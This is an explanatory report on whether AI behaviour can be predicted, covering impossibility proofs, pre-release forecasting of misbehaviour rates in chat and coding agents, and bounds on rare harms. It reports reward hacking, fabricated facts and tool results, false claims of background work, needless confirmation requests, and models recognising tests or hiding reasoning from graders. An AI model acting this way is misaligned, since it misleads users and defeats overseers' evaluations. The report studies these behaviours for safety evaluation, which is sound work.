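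Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, set out to prove that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict what a smarter-than-human system will do, even if they know its goals. His proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
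4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. So nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

The weak point is the move from step 1 to step 3. A dog can often predict that its owner will reach for the lead after breakfast, but this doesn't make the dog as smart as the owner. Step 1 must therefore mean predicting every decision in every situation. The proof then shows only that the predictor will miss some decisions, which is compatible with predicting 99 out of 100 correctly.

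Even perfect prediction doesn't take much intelligence if the predictor can run a copy of the system first, as with the 1,000 identical Feynman answers. Yampolskiy could reply that such a predictor is relying on the machine's intelligence. That seems to me a fair description, but it means the proof applies only to people without a copy, which excludes the system's developers.

Yampolskiy's claim is narrower than his title. He wrote that unpredictability does not rule out better-than-random statistical analysis, and that we might learn to predict an overall outcome "with some statistical certainty" even if we cannot predict all the steps. He also proposed measuring unpredictability by how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs, and guessed, without giving data, that this surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence. If he is right, unpredictability comes in degrees,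 and a forecaster can allow for it by giving wider probability ranges.

He concluded that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility", which doesn't follow. The £200 limit in the shop's payment software would stop even a brilliant agent from spending more, and the shop can know this without predicting any of the agent's decisions.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

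A more serious group of arguments comes from computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot work out. Suppose the shop runs this program on a customer's order number:

```
n = order number
while n is not 1:
    if n is even, replace n with n / 2
    otherwise, replace n with 3n + 1
pay £20,000
```

Order number 6 leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the program pays after eight steps. Order number 27 climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 steps to reach 1. Nobody knows whether every order number leads to a payment. This is the Collatz problem, and mathematicians have found neither an exception nor a proof that none exists.

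The halting problem is to determine whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and input. A similar argument applies to safety checks. Suppose a checker could read any program and always determine correctly whether it will ever pay out more than £200. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, describe how to defeat such a checker. An opponent writes a program that runs the checker on the program's own text and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker outputs "safe", the program pays £20,000, and if it outputs "unsafe", the program pays nothing. The checker is wrong in both cases, so nobody can build one that is always right.

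In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved the general version, known as Rice's theorem. If a property concerns what programs do, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which a procedure can check by counting.

### The argument that superintelligence cannot be contained

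In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied these results to a hypothetical AI far smarter than any human. They described a program called HaltHarm, which runs another program and harms people if and only if that program halts. A procedure that could always detect harm would therefore also solve the halting problem. They assumed that a superintelligence must be able to run any program on any input, since it has to react to an arbitrarily complex world. Under that assumption, no single procedure can decide in every case whether the system will do harm.

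The title of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, went well beyond this. Within weeks, researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk objected in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem. Fox (2024) went further in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, using his own formalism to argue that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether a machine has a trait such as being contained or moral.

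CSER's point about particular programs doesn't fully answer the proofs. If a particular system can run any program it receives as input, no procedure can predict what it will do for every input. A language model with unlimited external memory can in principle carry out any computation, so such a system is plausible. CSER's second reply, that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, therefore matters more. CSER noted that a person with pencil and paper can also carry out any computation, but people choose their calculations for reasons rather than arbitrarily.

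### What Rice's theorem leaves open

An undecidable problem can still have solvable cases. Nobody knows whether the order-number program always pays, but its last line shows the range of possible payments, so anyone can see that it will never pay £20,001.

Harder cases can sometimes be solved with years of work. Alfonseca and colleagues used the busy beaver problem to show how hard small programs can be to analyze. The problem is to find which simple machine of a given size writes the most symbols before it stops. When they published, about 40 five-state machines were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration called bbchallenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. There is still no method that works for all sizes.

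Developers can also remove the source of the difficulty by limiting how long a system can run. A single pass through a neural network always stops because it takes a fixed number of operations, but software can run the model repeatedly in a loop. The preprint of *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo and colleagues, 2024) notes that an agent may then keep going forever unless something limits its steps. If the shop limits its agent to 50 rounds, fixes the size of every input and records the random draws, a computer could in principle answer every yes-or-no question about the agent's outputs by trying all the cases.

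In practice it couldn't, because a message of 1,000 characters takes up about 8,000 bits, which allows 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible messages, a number with more than 2,400 digits. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that a fixed finite system is decidable but stresses how much computation this would take. He argues that no method of checking can be sound (never approving an unsafe system), complete (approving every safe one) and tractable (finishing in reasonable time) all at once.

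We lose least by giving up the second virtue. A checker that is allowed to return "don't know" can be both fast and trustworthy when it returns "safe". It will reject some harmless programs, but engineers can write programs simple enough to pass. Allowing "don't know" also addresses a worry that Iyad Rahwan, one of Alfonseca's co-authors, raised in the press release. While a containment procedure is still running, its operator can't tell whether it will ever finish. The operator can set a deadline and reject any program that hasn't been found safe by then.

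Alfonseca and colleagues accepted a different compromise, writing that approximate methods might make the error rate in judging machines arbitrarily small, though never zero. But an error rate depends on which programs or inputs are being judged. A checker that misjudges one in a million of the programs developers normally write may still misjudge every program written to fool it. Rice's theorem guarantees that such programs exist, but assessors can't use it to estimate how often they will meet one.

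### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita also considers an AI that rewrites its own code after an assessor has certified it as safe. He proves that, for a broad class of rewriting methods, no procedure can decide for every program whether the rewriting preserves the program's safety status. The proof treats "keeps its safety status when rewritten" as a property of programs and applies Rice's theorem to it.

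He concludes from this that only a system that has stopped changing what it does can have a lasting certificate. I think that's too strong. If every update may rewrite the refund agent but must leave the £200 limit in the payment software untouched, the agent can behave differently after each update while the limit still provably holds. Gumbau Mezquita would answer that such a system isn't fully general, since it can't rewrite everything. If so, his result is a reason to prevent the system from rewriting some parts.

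Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, has argued that AI safety is impossible on evolutionary grounds. If machinery one day maintains and reproduces itself without human help, he argues, parts whose effects help them persist and spread will become more common, whatever the designers intended. Making and running chips favours conditions that people can't survive, such as extreme temperatures and toxic chemicals. Landry concludes that such machinery would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for us.

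Selection pressure doesn't always overcome resistance. Designers might build in strong resistance to it, and human societies have kept up burdensome restraints for many generations. So the argument describes a possible danger but doesn't establish a logical necessity. It also fits oddly with the other proofs, because it relies on prediction. Landry claims to know where these systems will end up in the long run without knowing their individual actions, much as a climatologist projects the climate without forecasting each day's weather.

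### Having to run the system

Stephen Wolfram called a computation irreducible if no shortcut gives its result faster than running it. Adding the numbers from 1 to 1,000 has a shortcut, because the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives 500,500 without 999 additions. We know of no such formula for the number of steps in the order-number program, so we learn that 27 takes 111 steps by following them. Wolfram held that the only way to find out what many programs do is to run them. Language models seem to be like this too, at least for now, since generating a reply is the quickest known way to learn what it will be.

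But a tester can run a program many times and count the results without understanding what causes them. Of the order numbers from 1 to 100, 15 take more than 100 steps. That count may not hold for other order numbers, however. From 101 to 200, 23 take more than 100 steps, so a tester who had forecast another 15 would have been 8 too low, even though the program hadn't changed.

Summaries may also be easier to predict than details. Yampolskiy cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some irreducible cellular automata, the family of programs that includes the Game of Life, become predictable when described more coarsely. A simpler automaton then reproduces the large-scale behaviour without tracking every cell.

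In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) claim to prove from undecidability and irreducibility that full control of sufficiently general AI agents is impossible. They also measured how language models behaved in ten ethical debates, with 1,029 comments in all. Proprietary models rarely changed their opinions, while open models often did. This is an unintended example of a statistical regularity that irreducibility does not rule out. It is weak evidence about the two kinds of model, however, because a human provoked the proprietary models and other language models provoked the open ones.

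Running a system is a safe way to learn about it only if the run does no damage. A shop can test its agent with pretend payments, though an agent that can tell them from real ones may treat them differently. An AI that could escape its test environment might do so during the test and cause real damage.

### Does alignment require prediction?

Alignment is the task of building AI systems whose goals match our own. In *Pessimism about AI Safety*, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that alignment can't replace prediction, because we can't know a system's goals without first predicting some of what it will do.

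They consider three accounts of what it means for an AI to have a goal. On the first, a goal is just a summary of behaviour, so knowing the goal includes knowing the behaviour. Saying that rabbits like carrots, for instance, only means that they tend to eat them. On the second, the system picks up its goal in training, and the trainer can't be sure which goal it picked up. In their example, a robot that has learned to find the red square in a labyrinth might start painting the floor if given red paint, because it actually learned to prefer red ground. On the third, engineers write the goal in directly, but nobody knows how to do this with the systems now in use.

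They think we need to predict only whether the results of running the system will fall within a target set, such as the outcomes in which humanity survives or those in which the system doesn't lie to its operators. In this report's terms, that means predicting an output range, or at least a high probability of staying inside one. I find this part of the argument convincing. The shorter *Taming the Fire of Intelligence* sensibly concludes that training a model on human feedback shouldn't reassure anyone until they have grounds for predicting how the training will carry over to new situations.

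Their case that such predictions may be impossible is weaker. They argue, roughly, that no intelligent system can know with certainty how its own deliberation will turn out before it deliberates. A method for predicting whether the system is safe would, they say, have to be simpler than the system, so a sufficiently intelligent system could apply the method to itself. It would then know the result of its deliberation in advance, which is impossible, so they conclude that no such method exists.

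Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that this argument doesn't rule out probabilistic predictions. People predict their own choices with high confidence all the time, for example that they won't have ice cream for dinner. I think the argument also fails to rule out some predictions made with certainty. An agent that knows about the £200 limit knows that it won't pay £300, even if it is still undecided between a refund and a request for a photograph, so it can know the range of its choices before it makes one.

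A controller needs to represent only what matters to the quantity it controls. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at 20°C without modelling every draught. This counts against their second defence, which relies on a result from control theory called the good regulator theorem. They interpret the theorem to mean that anything that controls a system must have the same structure as that system, so the controller of a dangerous AI would be about as complex and dangerous as the AI.

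I think the best reply to the whole argument is that safety sometimes needs less prediction than alignment does. Melo and colleagues describe a filter that inspects each output before it takes effect and replaces any that fails a test with a harmless default. The operator then has to predict only the filter. The test is trivial for refunds, but nobody can write one for "does not harm anyone", so there the operator would still need to predict the system. *Taming the Fire of Intelligence* is right that the burden of proof lies with the developer, and showing that an impossibility proof fails doesn't show that a particular system is predictable.

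### Which kinds of prediction survive

None of the arguments excludes probabilistic forecasts, though none shows that anyone can make good ones either.

| Argument | Exact prediction | Probabilities | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy's proof | Rules out foreseeing every decision without a copy of the system | Untouched, as he says himself | Untouched |
| Rice's theorem, as Alfonseca and colleagues use it | Rules out one method that works for all programs | Allows estimates with a known error rate for a stated population | Rules out a checker that is always right about all programs, but allows proofs for particular or restricted ones |
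| Gumbau Mezquita on self-modification | Rules out one method that works for all programs | Untouched | Rules out a general guarantee if the system can rewrite everything, including its limits |
| Landry's argument | Not addressed | Not addressed | Predicts a disastrous long-run range, without proving it |
| Computational irreducibility | Requires running the system | Allows estimates from repeated runs | Allows any bound that someone can prove without a simulation |
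| The self-prediction argument | Rules out certainty about a deliberation, if its premises hold | Untouched, as its authors concede | Fails against limits imposed from outside |

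## Forecasting how often a released model misbehaves

Only experiments can show whether anyone can make good probabilistic forecasts of an AI system's behavior. In 2026, researchers at OpenAI forecast how often a new model would misbehave and then counted how often it did. Before looking at their results, we need to decide what a forecaster of an AI system should try to predict.

### Predicting success instead of behaviour

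*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recommends predicting whether a system's result will be acceptable, instead of what the system will do. For example, passengers in a self-driving car want to know whether they will arrive safely, but don't need to foresee every turn of the wheel. The paper calls the result being predicted the system's validity, which can be anything measurable, such as correctness, safety or energy use.

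The main example is six imaginary self-driving cars, A to F, that all succeed on 62.5% of journeys. Car A's success depends on how winding the road is, and car B's on how foggy it is. Cars C and D depend on both. The success of cars E and F has no simple relationship to bends and fog. A passenger of car A can look at the map and take the train if the road is winding, while a passenger of car F knows little beyond the average success rate.

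Knowing the route can improve a forecaster's Brier score much more for one car than for another. Suppose, to simplify, that car A always arrives on straight roads and never on winding ones. A forecaster who knows only the average will state 62.5% for every journey and score 0.234, whichever car it is. One who also knows the route can score a perfect 0 for car A, but may still score 0.234 for car F.

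The journal version, *Predictable artificial intelligence* by Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026), turns this into a definition. A system's unpredictability is the best average score that any forecaster in a given class can reach:

unpredictability = minimum, over forecasters in the class, of the average of S(forecast, outcome)

Here S is a score such as the Brier score. The class specifies what information the forecasters have and how complicated their rules can be. So car C is fairly unpredictable for forecasters who can use only one road condition, but much less so for those who can use two. Some unpredictability may remain for every forecaster, because some outcomes depend on chance.

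A system can be predictable without being good, as a car that never arrives is. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a language model that sends customers' complaints to one of five departments. If it chooses at random, it is right 20% of the time. They define predictability as the chance that the best forecaster correctly anticipates whether the model is right, and say this is also 20%. That seems wrong, because a forecaster who always predicts an error would be correct 80% of the time. Similarly, a forecaster who always predicts that a rare kind of misbehaviour won't occur will nearly always be right, so it is more useful to forecast how often it occurs.

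Forecasts of validity can come from people, from the system itself or from a separate model called an assessor. People forecast rather badly. Zhou and colleagues describe experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux in which one AI mistake on a seemingly easy question made participants distrust the system, and one success on a hard question made them trust it too much. Their average Brier score was about 0.25, which is what they would have scored by always answering 50%.

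A system's own confidence can predict its success better than an assessor does. In a test on reformatting data, the confidence of the largest GPT-3 model, an early language model from OpenAI, scored 0.096, against 0.125 for an assessor (lower is better). But the assessor could make its forecasts without anyone running GPT-3 first. When the researchers rejected every task to which the assessor gave less than a 1% chance of success, they avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. The share of correct answers among the remaining tasks was 69.2%, up from 55.2% among all tasks.

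More recent assessors are well calibrated. One called ADeLe rates how much a question requires each of 18 abilities, such as quantitative reasoning, and uses the ratings to forecast whether a given language model will answer correctly. Across 15 models, its probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 1 percentage point on average, and by about 2 on kinds of task absent from its training data. These results support premise 2, but they concern test questions, and the mix of requests that millions of users will send is harder to reproduce.

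### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), took that mix from real use. Their method has five steps:

1. Pick messages at random from users' recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
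4. Count how often each known kind occurs, and use that rate as the forecast.
5. After release, count again in the same way in real conversations.

The online shop could do this with its refund agent. It would take last month's complaints, remove the old agent's replies, and see how often the new agent refused a valid claim.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 with each of its predecessors GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four are "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before they reply. The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business customers, programmers who connect to the model directly, and conversations with attached files. The forecasts therefore cover a large part of ChatGPT's use,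 but not all of it.

They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content, such as hate, or harmful treatment of a user, such as encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to be working in the background. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a user who waited several hours for background work that the model kept promising and then admitted it couldn't do.

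To label so many replies, the researchers used GPT-5 with fixed instructions for each category. They compared their forecasts with two simpler methods. One was persistence, which assumes that each rate will be the same as the previous model's. The other used OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" tests, which consist of real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. These tests cover only nine of the categories.

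The researchers registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered their main forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were entirely retrospective.

### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between the forecast and observed rates over the three releases, on a logarithmic scale. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast was about 15 or about 7 in 100,000.

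These figures make the forecasts look better than they are. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and these differences stay roughly the same from one model to the next, so any method that uses the old rates will produce a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for persistence, which assumes the old rates won't change. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

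The formal comparison gave the same answer. The researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count. For a forecast rate p, and K cases of misbehaviour in N replies, the score is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

Lower scores are better. The simulation scored better than persistence, which assumes that nothing will change, in 11 of the 20 categories, but slightly worse on average. The p-value was 0.66, so if the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three. The study therefore found no overall gain over persistence.

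The individual categories varied a lot. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
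| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, false claims about tools tripled. The simulation forecast this almost exactly, while persistence missed it completely. In the last three rows, the simulation forecast a large fall, but the rate rose.

The average score depends heavily on a few common categories. The simulation lost about as much on fabricated facts as it gained on tool results. The researchers missed this loss at first because they had miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made persistence look much worse than it was. The p-value was 0.20 before they found the mistake.

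### Success on large changes

Williams and colleagues emphasize the categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where the simulation did better. For GPT-5.4, it came closer than persistence in 8 of these 11 categories, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less.

This comparison is unfair to persistence because it includes only rates that changed, and persistence by definition does badly on those. More importantly, assessors don't know before release which rates will change, so they can't use the simulation for those and persistence for the rest.

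The direction of change is a fairer test. Persistence doesn't predict a direction, so the simulation is compared with the Challenging Prompts. For large changes in the nine categories that both methods cover, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the Challenging Prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). Only 4 of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4 and the other 9 come from the retrospective forecasts, although the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* presents these percentages as results for GPT-5.4. Over all 27 changes, large and small, the simulation got 20 right and the Challenging Prompts got 16.

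Three of the comparison method's six mistakes on large changes were about extremism. None of the models had given extremist replies to the Challenging Prompts, so the method predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong each time. Without extremism, the simulation would score 9 of 10 and the comparison method 7 of 10, which is a smaller lead for the simulation.

An assessor knows the size of the forecast change in advance, so they can take only large ones seriously. Based on the rounded rates in the study's appendix, the simulation forecast a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases, and got the direction right in 10 of those. This is a small sample of mostly retrospective forecasts, but it suggests that a large forecast change in harmful content deserves attention before release.

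The simulation predicted the rates better than the Challenging Prompts did in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). This is weak evidence, because the researchers corrected a mistake in the comparison method after seeing the outcomes, and they say the result doesn't count as confirmation. The original forecasts from 6 March, the only ones made before release, did not clearly beat either the Challenging Prompts (p = 0.13) or persistence (p = 0.64).

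### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for what the researchers call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum but behaves as if it had searched the web. This behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, probably because something in training rewarded using the browser. OpenAI classes it as reward hacking, or earning a high score in training without doing what the designers wanted.

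The researchers' automated search found calculator hacking in simulated GPT-5.1 conversations without anyone having to think of the behaviour first and write a test for it. OpenAI could therefore have found it before release. But calculator hacking was fairly common, and it was the only new kind of misbehaviour the researchers knew of in ChatGPT conversations with these models, so we can't infer from this one success how often the search would miss something rarer.

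The simulation greatly underestimated how common calculator hacking would be in GPT-5.4. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the researchers found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Persistence, which assumes the rate stays the same, was off by a factor of 3. Someone relying on the simulation's forecast would have thought OpenAI had almost fixed the problem, when it had become three times as common. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method for now.

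They also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour above a rate of about 3 in 100,000. A behaviour at that rate should appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. Their search of real conversations found nothing new. The conclusion depends on their assumption that the search detects every new behaviour that occurs at least 10 times. The only evidence for this assumption is calculator hacking, which comes from a different model.

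### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because users send different messages to the new model. To separate these causes, the researchers ran another simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to messages that users had sent it. Any difference between this simulation and real use must come from the environment or from chance. The difference between this simulation and the original forecast shows the effect of the changed messages.

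The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between their software for generating replies and the software that serves ChatGPT's users. They say they have since fixed this difference, but they hadn't yet shown that the fix improves forecasts for a new model. The two kinds of error can partly cancel each other, so removing one may make some forecasts worse.

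Running more simulated conversations reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct errors caused by a simulated browser that behaves differently from the real one. Weather forecasters make a similar distinction between errors in the starting state and errors in the equations.

An assessor can partly correct such a bias by also simulating the old model. The simulated harassment rate for GPT-5.2 was 37.6, about a third below the real rate of 56.0. Scaling up the GPT-5.4 forecast by the same factor raises it from 36.5 to about 54, much closer to the observed 63.4. But the correction isn't reliable. For non-violent wrongdoing, it lowers the forecast from 12.0 to about 8, further from the observed rate of 11.4.

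Changes in users' messages mattered less, at least between these releases. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week for the same model than from one model to the next. OpenAI's changes to the model's instructions while it was in use may explain part of this weekly variation. The researchers now think they should have drawn their messages only from the last few weeks before release. They also warn that their results don't show what would happen if a new model were suddenly much more capable than the old one and people started using it differently.

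### Models that recognise tests

Developers usually test models on questions written for the purpose. A model that can distinguish these tests from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, may behave better when tested. Forecasts based on the tests would then underestimate how often it misbehaves after release.

Tests can greatly underestimate how often a model misbehaves if the model can distinguish them from real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the conversations it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 99% of tests, the tester will observe misbehaviour in 0.1% of them. If it also misclassifies 5% of real conversations as tests, it will misbehave in 9.5% of real conversations, 95 times the observed rate. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

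When OpenAI trained its models o3 and o4-mini to reason about a set of rules against scheming, the rate of covert actions in tests fell about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for o3. But OpenAI warned that the models may also have become better at recognising tests, in which case the fall overstates the improvement.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked separate copies of the model whether a conversation was real or a test. They searched its chain of thought for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. They also looked for metagaming, a broader kind of reasoning in which the model thinks about how someone might grade or monitor it.

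| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model labels the conversation a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Chain of thought mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–27% in alignment tests, 0% in tests of ability |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

Conventional tests are easy to spot, mostly because of their format, such as exam-style questions or requests to save the answer in a file called solution.py. The simulated conversations avoided this problem because real users had written the messages. I think this is the method's clearest advantage, and it doesn't depend on how accurate the rate forecasts were.

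The first row shows that GPT-5.2 can recognise tests when someone asks, but not that it thinks about this unprompted or behaves differently as a result. The other two rows come closer to showing this, but miss anything the model doesn't write down. Similar percentages don't prove that simulated and real conversations are indistinguishable, because the model could be picking out the 5% for different reasons in each.

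The model mentioned being tested less often in the simulation than in real use. A reply on the forum suggests that models become suspicious when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, which may happen more often in real use. If so, the simulation left out some of the situations in which a model might behave differently.

Awareness of being tested can also change between models. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that, during one stage of o3's training, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. This stage was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no alignment tests. A test that gave a fair estimate of one model's behaviour may therefore give a misleading estimate for its successor.

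*Deployment Awareness* argues that the problem is less serious than it seems, because a model may recognise most tests but not all of them. The model in the example above, which recognises 99% of tests, would misbehave about 10 times in 10,000 tests. A tester who looked at those 10 cases would know that the model can misbehave, but would still badly underestimate how often it does.

### Agents that use tools

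Replaying a conversation is harder when the model is an agent. Its next step may depend on what a search returned or which files existed that day, and one task can involve hundreds of such steps. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems during the simulation isn't a good solution, because it could cause the damage being forecast.

The researchers therefore had another language model simulate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. When the agent runs a command, the second model generates a plausible result. It can use the original task's record, a copy of the code from the date of the task, past tool results and read-only access to some network services.

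To check how realistic the simulation was, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real continuation of a task and a simulated one and asked which was real. Without the extra information, GPT-5.4 picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the share rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is a stricter test than comparing how often the model labels conversations as tests. But GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools, and a different judge might have spotted clues that it missed.

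A realistic-looking simulation can still give the wrong rates, so the researchers also simulated GPT-5.4 on tasks it had already done, and the simulated misbehaviour rates were close to the real ones. They then forecast rates for GPT-5.5, which were higher in most categories, but did not report how these forecasts compared with its later behaviour. The evidence that the method can forecast a new agent's behaviour is therefore much weaker than the evidence for chat.

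The researchers mostly simulated a single reply and found that simulating several in a row didn't meaningfully improve their estimates. For the refund agent, the method could forecast how often the next reply misstates the shop's policy, but it hasn't been shown to forecast the state of a dispute after twenty exchanges.

### Errors in the counting

The same graders label both the simulated and the real conversations, so their mistakes can go unnoticed. If a grader misses half of all lies in both sets, the forecast can match the outcome even though both are half the true rate. The study therefore tests whether the researchers can forecast how often the graders will report misbehavior, which may differ from how often it occurs.

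The graders for dishonesty also rely on the chain of thought. A reply counts as fabricating facts if it presents a claim as true when the model's reasoning indicates that the claim is untrue. If a future model writes down less of its reasoning, or hides its intentions, the measured rate of dishonesty may fall even though the model is no more honest.

Sheahan tested such graders by having OpenAI's models rate how serious various kinds of misbehaviour were and comparing the ratings with those of human experts. GPT-5's ratings agreed with the experts' more than those of the older o3 and o1 did, and GPT-5 was also better at finding real problems without raising false alarms.

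Sheahan also found that a user's reaction often reveals a problem that the reply alone does not. In one case, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, and the macro deleted entire rows, which became clear only when the user ran it and complained. A simulation that stops at the new model's reply does not include the complaint, so its grader might well label the macro harmless. The researchers could also miss such cases after release, because they again labelled one reply at a time.

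### What outsiders can check

Everyone who wrote the study works at OpenAI, and the conversations it used are private, so outsiders can't easily repeat it. The researchers therefore tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

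The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts made with OpenAI's recent data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Although they are less accurate than what OpenAI can produce with its own data, they give an outside auditor some way to check a developer's claims.

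Outside auditors usually can't see a model's full chain of thought either. When the researchers hid it from the graders, the average error for dishonesty and similar misbehaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. The test used only chat conversations, and the ones from WildChat came from ChatGPT itself, so the forecasts may be less accurate for agents or for other companies' models.

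## Estimating outputs too rare to appear in tests

OpenAI's replayed conversations can show how often a model misbehaves only if the misbehaviour occurs in the replays, and the worst outputs may be too rare to appear there. Suppose the online shop tests its refund agent on 3,000 complaints and never sees it pay an obvious fraudster. The shop has learned something about how often such payments happen, but less than it might seem.

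### What zero failures shows

Suppose the agent fails on each complaint with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in n complaints is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate would rarely produce a clean record, so statisticians set the upper bound at the rate that would do so only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 3,000 clean trials, the shop can put the failure rate below about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. A rate just under that bound would still mean about 1,000 failures in a million uses. The shop would need 3 million clean trials to lower the bound to 1 in a million.

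Requiring a higher confidence level gives a weaker bound from the same test. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends an exact formula that works for any confidence level. At 99% confidence, the bound for 3,000 trials rises to about 1 in 650.

The rule also holds only if the tester notices every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing drug trials, warns that zero detected events doesn't mean a drug is harmless, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. If the shop's grader catches only half of the fraudulent payments, the bound doubles to 1 in 500.

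Independence is harder to guarantee for agents. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that tasks are not independent when memory or tool use links one to the next. If the shop's 3,000 messages came from 30 long conversations, and the messages in each conversation tended to succeed or fail together, the test would be closer to 30 trials than to 3,000, and the bound would be about 1 in 10.

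### Near misses

A tester can learn more from the same complaints by measuring how close each one came to causing a failure. The agent's replies are random draws, so an agent that refused once might not refuse the same complaint again.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B's most probable answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions, but 10,000 random draws per question produced at least one harmful answer for 74% of them. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 1.6% and 64%. The two models would have looked equally safe in a test that used only the most probable answer to each question.

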